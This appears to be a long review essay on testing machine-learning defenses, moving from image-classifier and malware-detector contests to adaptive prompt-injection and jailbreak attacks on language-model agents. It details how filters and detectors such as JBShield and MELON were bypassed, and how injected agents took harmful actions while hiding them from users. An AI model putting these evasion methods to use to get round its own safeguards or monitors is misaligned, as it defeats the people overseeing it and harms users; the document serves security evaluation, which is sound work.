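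Suppose a classifier takes a single pixel as input and gives the wrong label when the brightness is above 0.63. The pixel starts at 0.60, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.06. Without a defense, each small increase raises the error a little, so the attacker keeps going and soon passes 0.63. Now suppose a defense first rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth. Both 0.59 and 0.61 become 0.6, so the error doesn't change, the gradient is zero, and the attack stops where it started. But 0.66 is within the limit and rounds to 0.7, which the classifier still gets wrong. An attacker who calculates the gradient as if there were no rounding will find it.

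Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sort such defenses into three kinds and give a remedy for each:

- *Shattered gradients* come from steps such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defense forward but puts a smooth approximation in its place when calculating the gradient.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from random changes to the image or the network. A gradient calculated for one random draw misleads on the next, so the attacker averages over many draws.
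- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from long chains of computation, such as a cleaning procedure with many steps. The attacker approximates the chain or rewrites the problem so that the gradient need not pass through it.

The results for five defenses, all at the pixel limits shown, were as follows.

| Defense | Images and limit | Accuracy in the earlier test | After re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
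| Denoiser (first place in 2017) | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% (Uesato and colleagues) |
| Random resizing (used by second place) | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% (Uesato and colleagues) |
| PixelDefend, a many-step cleaner | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% (Athalye and colleagues) |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80% | 30% (Athalye and colleagues) |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 47% (Athalye and colleagues) |

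Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. Thermometer encoding turns each brightness into a row of ones and zeros, a finer version of the rounding above. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, combining the two left the model more vulnerable to attack than adversarial training alone did. The encoding had severely weakened the attack that its inventors used to make training images, so the model was trained on weak attacks.

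An evaluator can look for several signs that a defense is hiding its gradients. An attack that takes one large step may do better than one that takes many small steps, or random guessing may find images that fool the model when the gradient attack does not. An attack with no limit on pixel changes may succeed less than 100% of the time, even though it could replace the whole picture. Images made to attack a different model may also work better than attacks on the model itself. With thermometer encoding, the inventors' full-access attack left 80% accuracy, while images made to attack another model left 67%.

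### Three critiques and what they sampled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), the earliest of three large critiques, tested ten methods from the first seven papers that proposed to detect adversarial images. The selection matters because critics who pick their own targets can make any field look hopeless. Six methods did much worse than their inventors believed against a strong general attack made without knowledge of the detector. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of it, but attacks designed to evade it always succeeded, with changes to the image that were on average only 10% larger.

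Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, held.

Researchers responded by writing adaptive attacks on their own defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of papers doing this rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team then attacked thirteen recent defenses from the main conferences. Without needing new techniques, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, usually to that of an ordinary model. Many inventors had tested their defense with an attack that beat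 an earlier one, without working out how to adapt the attack to their own.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen can't be read as a failure rate for the whole field. But they reported every defense they had initially chosen, and all had passed peer review. The result is strong evidence that inventors' own adaptive tests were unreliable. Later experiments on language-model defenses found much the same.

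These critiques don't test patching, though, because the experiments end after the attackers respond to the defense, before anyone repairs it. Athalye and colleagues warn that blocking the particular attack that worked, for instance by adjusting a setting, does not make a defense robust, and that a changed defense needs to be tested with a new attack designed with knowledge of the change.

### The models that kept their scores

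The main contrary case is adversarial training, in the form that Madry, Makelov and colleagues introduced in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). During training, an attack repeatedly searches for the worst permitted change to each image, and the model learns from the result. In symbols, the training looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ], with each pixel's change in δ at most ε,

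where x is an image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. This is the problem of the defender who moves first, restricted to small changes of pixels.

The group then invited anyone to attack two of its networks. It kept the trained weights secret at first and published them later, so the leaderboards offer a rare measurement of how much secrecy helped the defense. *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used images of handwritten digits and let attackers change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a generous limit. *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set the limit at 8/255. The figures are the accuracy left after the best attack.

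| Challenge | Weights secret | When the full-access leaderboard opened | Best later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 92.8% | 89.6% (November 2017) | 88.0% (August 2021) |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 63.4% | 47.0% (December 2017) | 44.7% (August 2018) |

New attacks lowered the digit network's accuracy by 1.6 points over nearly four years, with about half of that drop in the first nine months. On CIFAR-10, access to the weights lowered the defense's accuracy by 16 points, and eight months of better attacks lowered it by another two. The original paper had reported 46% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network under a full-access attack, which proved an excellent forecast.

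These scores held when so many others collapsed, partly because the training attack was already close to the best available and nothing in the model obstructed it. Uesato and colleagues checked for hidden gradients by attacking an adversarially trained network with a method that uses no gradient. For only 0.2% of the images, this method succeeded where the ordinary attack had failed. The contest rules also helped, because later attackers had to stay within the same pixel limits that the model had trained on. The claimed scores were also modest, and 47% accuracy under attack has less room to fall than an advertised 80%.

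Outside those limits the protection is much less dependable. Athalye and colleagues note that training on one measure of distortion, the largest change to any pixel, gives only limited robustness to attacks that use another. Kurakin and colleagues mention that large changes to background pixels may fool such a model even though a person could still classify the picture easily. The leaderboards therefore suggest that a fixed test can stay accurate for years if the permitted attacks form a closed set that the defender can search during training, but few deployed systems can restrict attackers to such a set.

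Two tools made this kind of testing routine. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of attacks, some with full access to the model and some without, that needs no tuning for each defense. In a large study, it lowered almost every accuracy figure that the defenses' inventors had reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models with AutoAttack. It restricts defenses that use randomness or run an optimization loop, because they often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. It also accepts later adaptive attacks and is meant to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

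The digit leaderboard is a rough check on how well AutoAttack's results hold up. Croce entered one of its components, Square Attack, in January 2020 and reduced the network's accuracy to 88.25%. The best attack of the next nineteen months got only a quarter of a point lower. But standard attacks work well on that kind of network. RobustBench scores are stable partly because its entry rules exclude the designs whose scores used to collapse, and it would be a mistake to expect the same stability from AutoAttack on a defense that breaks those rules.

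### Malware detectors

Malware contests have no equivalent of the limit that image contests place on changes to pixels. An attacker may alter a malicious program in any way that gets it past the detector and keeps it working. The defender therefore cannot list the permitted changes and train on the worst of them. The attack is also difficult, because careless changes break the program.

The yearly Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition began in 2019 with attackers only. Elastic's announcement, *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, warned that with enough work anyone can get around any single protection, and recommended several layers of protection. In 2020 the organizers added a track for defenders, who submitted detectors that the other contestants tried to evade.

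A team from the Technical University of Braunschweig won the defender track that year, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*. In *Against All Odds* (2020), Quiring, Pirch and colleagues credit their win to a combination of defenses: several kinds of classifier, measures against files that the detector interprets differently from the computer running them, and a stateful defense, which takes earlier submissions into account. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná came second as defenders and first as attackers.

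Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced that the 2021 contest would run from August 6 to September 17, with a new track for evading phishing detectors. Ceschin and Botacin won the malware attack track again, and this time also won the defender track, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC*. Mosquera's *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* reports that the same person placed second in both. The 2022 contest targeted face recognition and phishing detectors, according to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), so the malware defender track can be compared across only two years.

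Ceschin and Botacin rose from second place in defense in 2020 to first in 2021, which suggests that their skill as defenders lasted at least a year. We can't tell from the rankings whether the 2020 detectors would have stopped the 2021 attacks, because the 2021 attackers were working against new entries. In more than one contest, the best defenders were also among the best attackers. TSAIL won on both sides in 2017, and so did the Paraná team in 2021. Strong teams may just be good at both, but people who had spent weeks breaking detectors probably also knew which weaknesses to fix in their own.

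Moving target defenses change malware detectors while they are in use. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested several of these defenses with new attack strategies, which raised the evasion rate by up to 50% over earlier ones. Changing detectors therefore does not by itself replace learning from attacks, and a test of a moving defense can be as misleading as a test of a fixed one if the attacks were not designed for it.

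### Where classifier testing stands in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training remains the standard defense, now with larger networks and longer training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) uses four main models, all adversarially trained. Two of them were loaded through RobustBench, and the paper also uses 17 other models from its leaderboard. The main models' robustness figures are for changes of at most 4/255, the smallest of the four limits in the 2017 contest. Testers now assume attackers have far more knowledge than that contest assumed, but they test a smaller range of changes.

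Other recent work widens what evaluators measure. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines attacks that look for the smallest change that fools a classifier, so a ranking doesn't depend on one chosen limit on the size of the change. *VanillaBench* (2026) deals with the accuracy that robust models lose on ordinary inputs. A developer deciding whether to deploy such a model needs that figure as much as the score under attack.

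The most consequential change may be that language models could do the attacking. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defense needs its own analysis. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* publishes logs of language models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, trying to break published image defenses automatically. Those models are now several generations old, so their failures would be weak evidence of what current models can do. Experts published re-attacks about four to six months after the 2017 contest. If current models can do this work well, such attacks could take place before a contest's organizers announce a winner.

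## Experiments that re-attack language-model defenses

Defenses for language models have fared much like those for image classifiers. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and eleven colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere released *The Attacker Moves Second*, which they later presented at the USENIX Security conference. They designed attacks for twelve recent defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

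The paper criticizes how developers test their own defenses. Developers usually run a list of known attacks, or a general-purpose attack program with little compute, and neither is tailored to the defense. The paper calls this worse than the practice in image-classifier research a decade earlier.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study repeats the same four steps. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the best and updates the way it produces the next batch. Four kinds of attacker carried out this loop:

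- *Gradient attacks* calculate which replacement words would make the wanted reply more likely, much as an image attacker does with pixels. This works less well on text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount and a small rewording can have large, unpredictable effects. The team used this method on only one defense.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a language model to write attacks. For each target, the model ran 32 sessions of five attempts, seeing the reply and a score after each one. It also received the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense.
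- *Search* leaves the attacking model unchanged and builds up a pool of past attacks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of them with their results and wrote eight variations at a time, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- *People* took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

If each attempt were marked only as a success or a failure, the search would be random until its first success, so in the search attack a second language model rated each failure from 1 to 10. Scores can also mislead the attacker. In one case, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such tricks.

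### The twelve defenses

Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside data, and RPO adds wording tuned automatically against known jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers and succeeded in every case it tried against StruQ. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated workplace, travel, banking and chat tasks for agents, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

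Four other defenses, Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, are filters that flag suspicious text. The last two defenses, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the outside data, and treats it as a sign of injection if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON attributes them to the outside data.

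Most of these defenses were tested the same way, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with four base models. Each cell in the table gives the share of scenarios broken by AgentDojo's standard prewritten attack, then the share broken by the search attack within 800 queries. MetaSecAlign appears as a base model because it is a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.3.

| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
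|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
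| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

Spotlighting's rise from 1% to 99% comes from the last column, where the base model already resisted the prewritten attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly stopped even that attack. GPT-5 Mini scored 0% with every defense and without one, so the static test can't show whether any of them helped. *AutoDojo* (2026) had the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. Static attacks on that model succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defense, so any filter added to it would have looked nearly perfect.

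The static test was better at predicting which defense would do best than at predicting how well it would do. PIGuard had the lowest or joint-lowest static rate on all four models, and the lowest adaptive rate on three of them. But on MetaSecAlign, Spotlighting was one of the best defenses in the static test and tied for worst in the adaptive one.

PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks that much legitimate work will stop some attacks almost by chance. According to the paper, the filters probably wouldn't hold up as well if their owners reduced false alarms to a practical level.

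The paper also says the prompting defenses offer no improvement over the undefended model. This is fair for three of the base models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success from 75% to 47%. The difference may be partly luck, since the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. The team plausibly expects that more runs would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

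The attacks on MELON show how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. On Llama, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON, because it happened to find attacks that worked only in the first of MELON's two runs. When the team gave it the MELON paper and implementation, it searched specifically for such attacks and succeeded 95% of the time.

### The human contest

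More than 500 people entered the contest, and together they beat all 40 challenges, which covered five defenses and ten models. They didn't know that some of the models had a defense, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran.

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares people with the search program on 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person broke each scenario, while the program broke 20 (69%). But this compares the combined results of up to several hundred contestants with one run of one program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two broke fewer than the program. People's advantage seems to have come mainly from having many contestants with different ideas.

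It may also have shrunk since. The search program used a 2025 model to write its attacks, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that defenders resist fewer attacks as the attacking model gets stronger.

The results look very different when measured by the share of submissions that succeeded. The organizers ran each task with and without a defense, and in 17 of the 30 pairings of model and defense, the success rate was higher with the defense. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The two versions were separate challenges, so contestants could bring a working attack from one to the other, and the prize for the shortest successful prompt gave them a reason to keep resubmitting it. The higher rate therefore does not show that Spotlighting helps attackers. MELON was the exception among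 the defenses, with a lower success rate in five of its six pairings. Some challenges count as beaten even though their success rates round to 0.0%.

### Results from other teams

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result seven months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses on agents built on two small open models, using 100 test cases. Their attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense.

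Zhan and colleagues' most useful comparison comes close to isolating the effect of tailoring an attack to a defense. One defense was a perplexity filter, which blocks text a language model finds very improbable, such as the gibberish that gradient attacks often produce. Attack strings optimized against an undefended Llama 3 agent got past the filter and succeeded 22% of the time, while strings optimized to account for the filter succeeded 61% of the time. Against a defense that paraphrases outside text, tailoring raised success from 8% to 54%. However, the researchers had full access to the models and defenses, which few outside attackers have.

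In CAISI's agent-hijacking test, where the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81%, the attacks came from human red-teamers rather than gradient-based optimization. The red-teamers wrote them using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and tested them on tasks they had set aside, so the increase can't be explained by attacks that work only on the tasks they were written for. The same attacks also worked in the travel, banking and chat environments.

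A more recent comparison found a much smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran static attacks and six adaptive ones against seven defenses. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Averaged over this model and a small Llama model, the gap was 15.8 percentage points. The gap may be smaller partly because they took the strongest of several static attacks for each defense, whereas Nasr's team used a single prewritten attack.

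Even this gap may be overstated. He and colleagues measured static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset." If those cases were easier to break, some of the gap comes from the choice of cases. A fair comparison would report static-attack results on the same 40.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit the logic of a defense. JBShield checks a model's internal activity for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high, so an attacker needs to suppress only one. The reported attack success rate against JBShield had been 0% in some settings. By suppressing the harmful-content signal, Derya and Sunar achieved success rates of up to 53.4% against the detector and up to 30.7% against the full system, which also tries to correct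 the model's behavior.

Developers of defenses have begun to run adaptive tests themselves. A defense trained by He and colleagues kept the success rate of all six of their adaptive attacks below 10%. Derya and Sunar's replacement for JBShield held a tailored attack to a 7% success rate, with 13 times the computation. *AttriGuard* (2026) gave its attacker a description of the defense and 200 tries per case. These tests are better than a list of old attacks, but developers of image defenses had also run adaptive tests before Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined. An outside team should attack the new defenses before anyone relies on these figures.

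*RAISED* (2026) reports a failed attack well. The paper tested its defense with an adaptive attack program, but for most combinations of model and defense the program never had a success to learn from. The paper states that a failed optimization run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to static attacks, although it could have reported a success rate near zero.

### Fifteen rounds against current models

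Most of these studies tested small or older models, but *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each as both attacker and defender, in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defender decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker controls the authors' reply to the reviewers. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could learn from the defender's responses, while the defender started every round with no memory of the earlier ones.

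After the first round, the success rates were 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, attacks had succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gave a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, which they have since revised.

The overall rates average over large differences between scenarios. In a follow-up with 60 battles per defender, attackers got Opus to reveal another user's password in 30 battles, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In the paper-review scenario, attacks succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 battles, against GPT-5.4 in 1 and against Opus in none. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 across the 21 scenarios (0.21 in the conference abstract). An organizer could therefore change the winner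 by choosing different scenarios.

The scoring rule can also change how models rank. Under the main rule, attackers beat Opus in 25 of 315 battles and GPT-5.4 in 30. Under a broader rule, which counts protected text anywhere in the output, they beat Opus in 48 and GPT-5.4 in 34. Small differences in overall rates are a poor basis for choosing between models, even when the test is adaptive.

### Are the attackers' budgets realistic?

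Nasr's team gave its attackers plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much work that would take. They argue that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of GPUs is not secure in the way good encryption is. A company might reply that most of its attackers will never use that much computing power.

This reply is weak for the 2025 defenses, because breaking them took few queries. Counting only the scenarios that the search broke, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110 for every combination in the table. Some defenses did raise the median. MetaSecAlign's training, for instance, raised it from 14 queries to 37, but that increase would make little difference to an automated attacker.

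The attacker's query budget matters more for newer models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. Reporting only one of these figures would be misleading. *AutoPI* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting success as a function of the number of attempts.

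Extending such a curve beyond the tested budget is risky. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's instructions and let an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attacks per round. Some of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. After 25 rounds, none of the five single defenses that depended on the model's own judgment had leaked everything. All five then had a severe leak between rounds 39 and 277. In each case, the attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded, so a defender watching the early rounds would have had little warning.

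### Do real attackers get this much feedback?

The search attack received the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker would rarely see. This is a serious objection because feedback helps attackers a great deal. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when they could not.

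Part of the objection doesn't apply to the human contest, because contestants got no confidence scores and didn't know which defense they faced, if any. They still beat every challenge. But they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which an attacker who hides instructions on a web page usually can't see.

That attacker can still practice elsewhere, for example by opening an account with the same product. Jain and colleagues tested how well such practice carries over by replaying 62 successful attack sequences. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model, but in only 11.8% of trials on a different one. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

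Attackers therefore seem to need practice on the right model, though not necessarily on the right task, since CAISI's attacks carried over to environments their writers hadn't used. Anyone can practice on a public product, so its developer should assume that attackers have feedback. The objection is stronger for a private agent built on an undisclosed model, at least until someone finds out which model it is.

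### Defenses in combination

Most of these experiments tested one defense at a time, while a careful company would use several. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a few independent warning signals should be harder to evade than a single stronger one, because the attacker has to avoid all of them. Zhan and colleagues list the lack of combined defenses as a limitation of their study. *The Attacker Moves Second* says its attacks kept working against several stacked filters, but gives no separate success rates for the combinations.

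Deep and colleagues give figures that support combining defenses. With all of their defenses except a filter on the model's output, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each single defense that relied on the model eventually allowed leaks scoring at least 0.9. The combination didn't stop leaks, but it made them much less severe within the test's 500 rounds.

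The headline result is that the output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the model's instructions, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This shows that the filter stops word-for-word copying, which is useful, but not that the secrets were safe. The scoring program also looked only for exact copies of text from the instructions, ignoring capitalization. If an attacker had persuaded the model to write a secret in code or spell it out with spaces, the reply could have passed the filter and been counted as safe.

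Some defenses limit what an agent can do instead of trying to recognize attacks. CaMeL, for example, plans the agent's actions before reading any untrusted data, so the data can't add new steps. Nasr's team left such systems out because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The team also notes that these designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that no one had yet tested these designs with the systematic independent attacks that defenses inside the model have faced. The poor record of filters and prompts shouldn't be extended to these designs, but the designs' good scores on static tests aren't strong evidence that they are secure.

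### Casual attackers

A defense that a determined expert can break may still be worth having. Nasr's team accepts this for filters, which are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. In their table, PIGuard cuts the success rate of the prewritten attack on Gemini from 30% to zero. If most of a company's attackers copy attacks from the internet, the success rate of prewritten attacks may be the more relevant figure for the next few weeks.

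Its relevance fades as attackers share what works. A casual attacker doesn't need to understand a defense if an expert has already published an attack that beats it. The replays by Jain and colleagues suggest that a reused attack will work about two-thirds of the time on the model it was made for.

### When the defender gets a turn

Like the re-attacks on image classifiers, nearly all of these experiments end before anyone repairs the defense, so they show only how badly a frozen defense can fail. Nobody retrained PIGuard on the attacks that had beaten it and then measured how long the search program needed to beat it again. The 71% success rate against the frozen version therefore doesn't show whether a developer could fix the problem in a day or could never fix it.

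Some updates achieve little. Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt, but their attack worked every time because the detector still flagged a prompt only when it found both signals.

Jain and colleagues tried a more substantial change, adding a paragraph that told the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. They then let Opus attack again for up to 15 rounds. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In the two scenarios that involved false claims of authority, the weakness the patch was written for, it fell from 23 of 90 battles to none. In the password scenario, which involved a different weakness, it stayed at 18 of 45. The attacker started each time with no record of what had beaten the old version, so the test doesn't show how the patch would fare against people who had been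 working on the system for months.

They also let the defender remember earlier rounds. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, attacks succeeded in 17 of 54 battles, down from 31. A defender that sees a series of suspicious requests has more evidence of an attack than one that sees each request alone, but an attacker can often remove this advantage by opening a new conversation, unless the provider recognizes that the conversations came from the same person.

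## Public arenas where the models stay fixed

In most of the experiments on language-model defenses, a single research team designed the attacks. A public arena lets hundreds of people with different ideas attack the same frozen systems. Three arenas have published enough data to check some of the forecasts based on contest scores.

### The three contests

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, an academic conference on machine-learning security, in which participants built the defenses as well as attacking them. Teams first wrote defenses to stop GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 from revealing a secret string in their instructions. A defense could add instructions and filter the model's replies. The organizers accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defenses after testing whether the model could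 still do ordinary tasks. Attackers could then practice on each defense with random secrets before making a limited number of scored attempts to extract a fixed secret.

The attackers extracted the secret in 5,461 of 137,063 chats (4%), and every defense failed at least once. The 4% makes the defenses look stronger than they were, partly because it includes all the practice chats. The data contain 1,186 pairings of a team with a defense it attacked, and the team got the secret in 610 of them (51%).

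All three winning defenses used decoys, which are false secrets for the model to reveal in place of the real one. Attackers noticed that the same strings kept coming back, concluded that they were fake and told the model to ignore them. Defenders could have countered this by changing the decoys in every conversation, but the rules didn't let them revise their defenses in response. Two of the three winning defense teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, also won prizes for their attacks, much as the best defenders in the image and malware contests were often strong attackers. Debenedetti and colleagues report that participants often expected, correctly, that other teams would build defenses like their own.

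Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge was much larger, with almost 2,000 people making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a much higher average rate, 12.7%, because it divides the successes by user sessions. By that measure, instructions hidden in outside data worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in the chat. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, one of the organizers, puts the rate at one violation in every 25 chats.

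The first edition of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena followed in late 2025. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents in 41 scenarios. The agent used simulated tools in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in eight. Dziemian and colleagues left four pilot scenarios out of the main results. They asked vendors to switch off any safety filters around their models, so the scores measure the models alone.

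| | SaTML 2024 | Agent challenge, 2025 | Injection arena, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 44 defenses on two models | 22 models | 13 models |
| Attackers | 65 teams | almost 2,000 people | 464 people |
| Attempts | 137,063 | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 5,461 | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success per attempt | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Broken at least once | every defense | every behavior on every model | every model, on 35% to 100% of goals |

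The overall success rates differ by less than one percentage point, although the targets range from GPT-3.5 to the much newer Claude Opus 4.5. This may be a coincidence, but a contest's overall rate is a poor way to compare models from different years, because organizers choose how hard the tasks are and participants can abandon targets they fail to break.

### One model, three failure rates

Attack success rates in the injection arena ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers counted an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply met certain criteria, chiefly that it didn't reveal the attack. Concealment matters because a user who sees an ordinary summary of the day's email has no reason to check the log for an unauthorized action.

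This rule lowers the models' rates to varying degrees. When attackers got Opus 4.5 to take the harmful action, its reply also met the criteria only 23.7% of the time. It must therefore have taken the action in about 2% of attempts, roughly four times the published rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the criteria in 53% of those cases. Gemini failed 17 times as often as Opus by the published measure, but only about eight times as often counting harmful actions alone. The higher rates are more relevant to a company that would lose money on a fraudulent payment whether or not the user noticed it at the time.

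By a third measure, the share of goals reached, participants broke Opus 4.5 on 13 of the 37 goals, or 35%. They made about 12,000 attempts on it, an average of 324 per goal. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have reached about 30 of the 37 goals, or 80%. The successes clustered on a minority of goals, as in Anthropic's tests with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.5% rate therefore far understates the risk for a developer whose agent performs one of the 13 vulnerable tasks. It may overstate the risk for the other 24, though participants may have given up on those goals too early.

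### How steady the scores were

The number of successful attacks on each model grew almost linearly with the number of attempts, so the success rate against a model halfway through would have predicted its final total fairly well. This is probably the most accurate forecast in the arena data, but also the easiest, because the participants and the models stayed the same.

The straight line is a little surprising, because attackers who learn should succeed more often over time. The lines for several models did steepen between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found methods they could reuse. New scenarios in the second week may have offset some of that learning. The line doesn't show that people kept finding new weaknesses at a constant rate, because the organizers removed only exact copies and counted slightly reworded versions of a successful attack as separate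 successes.

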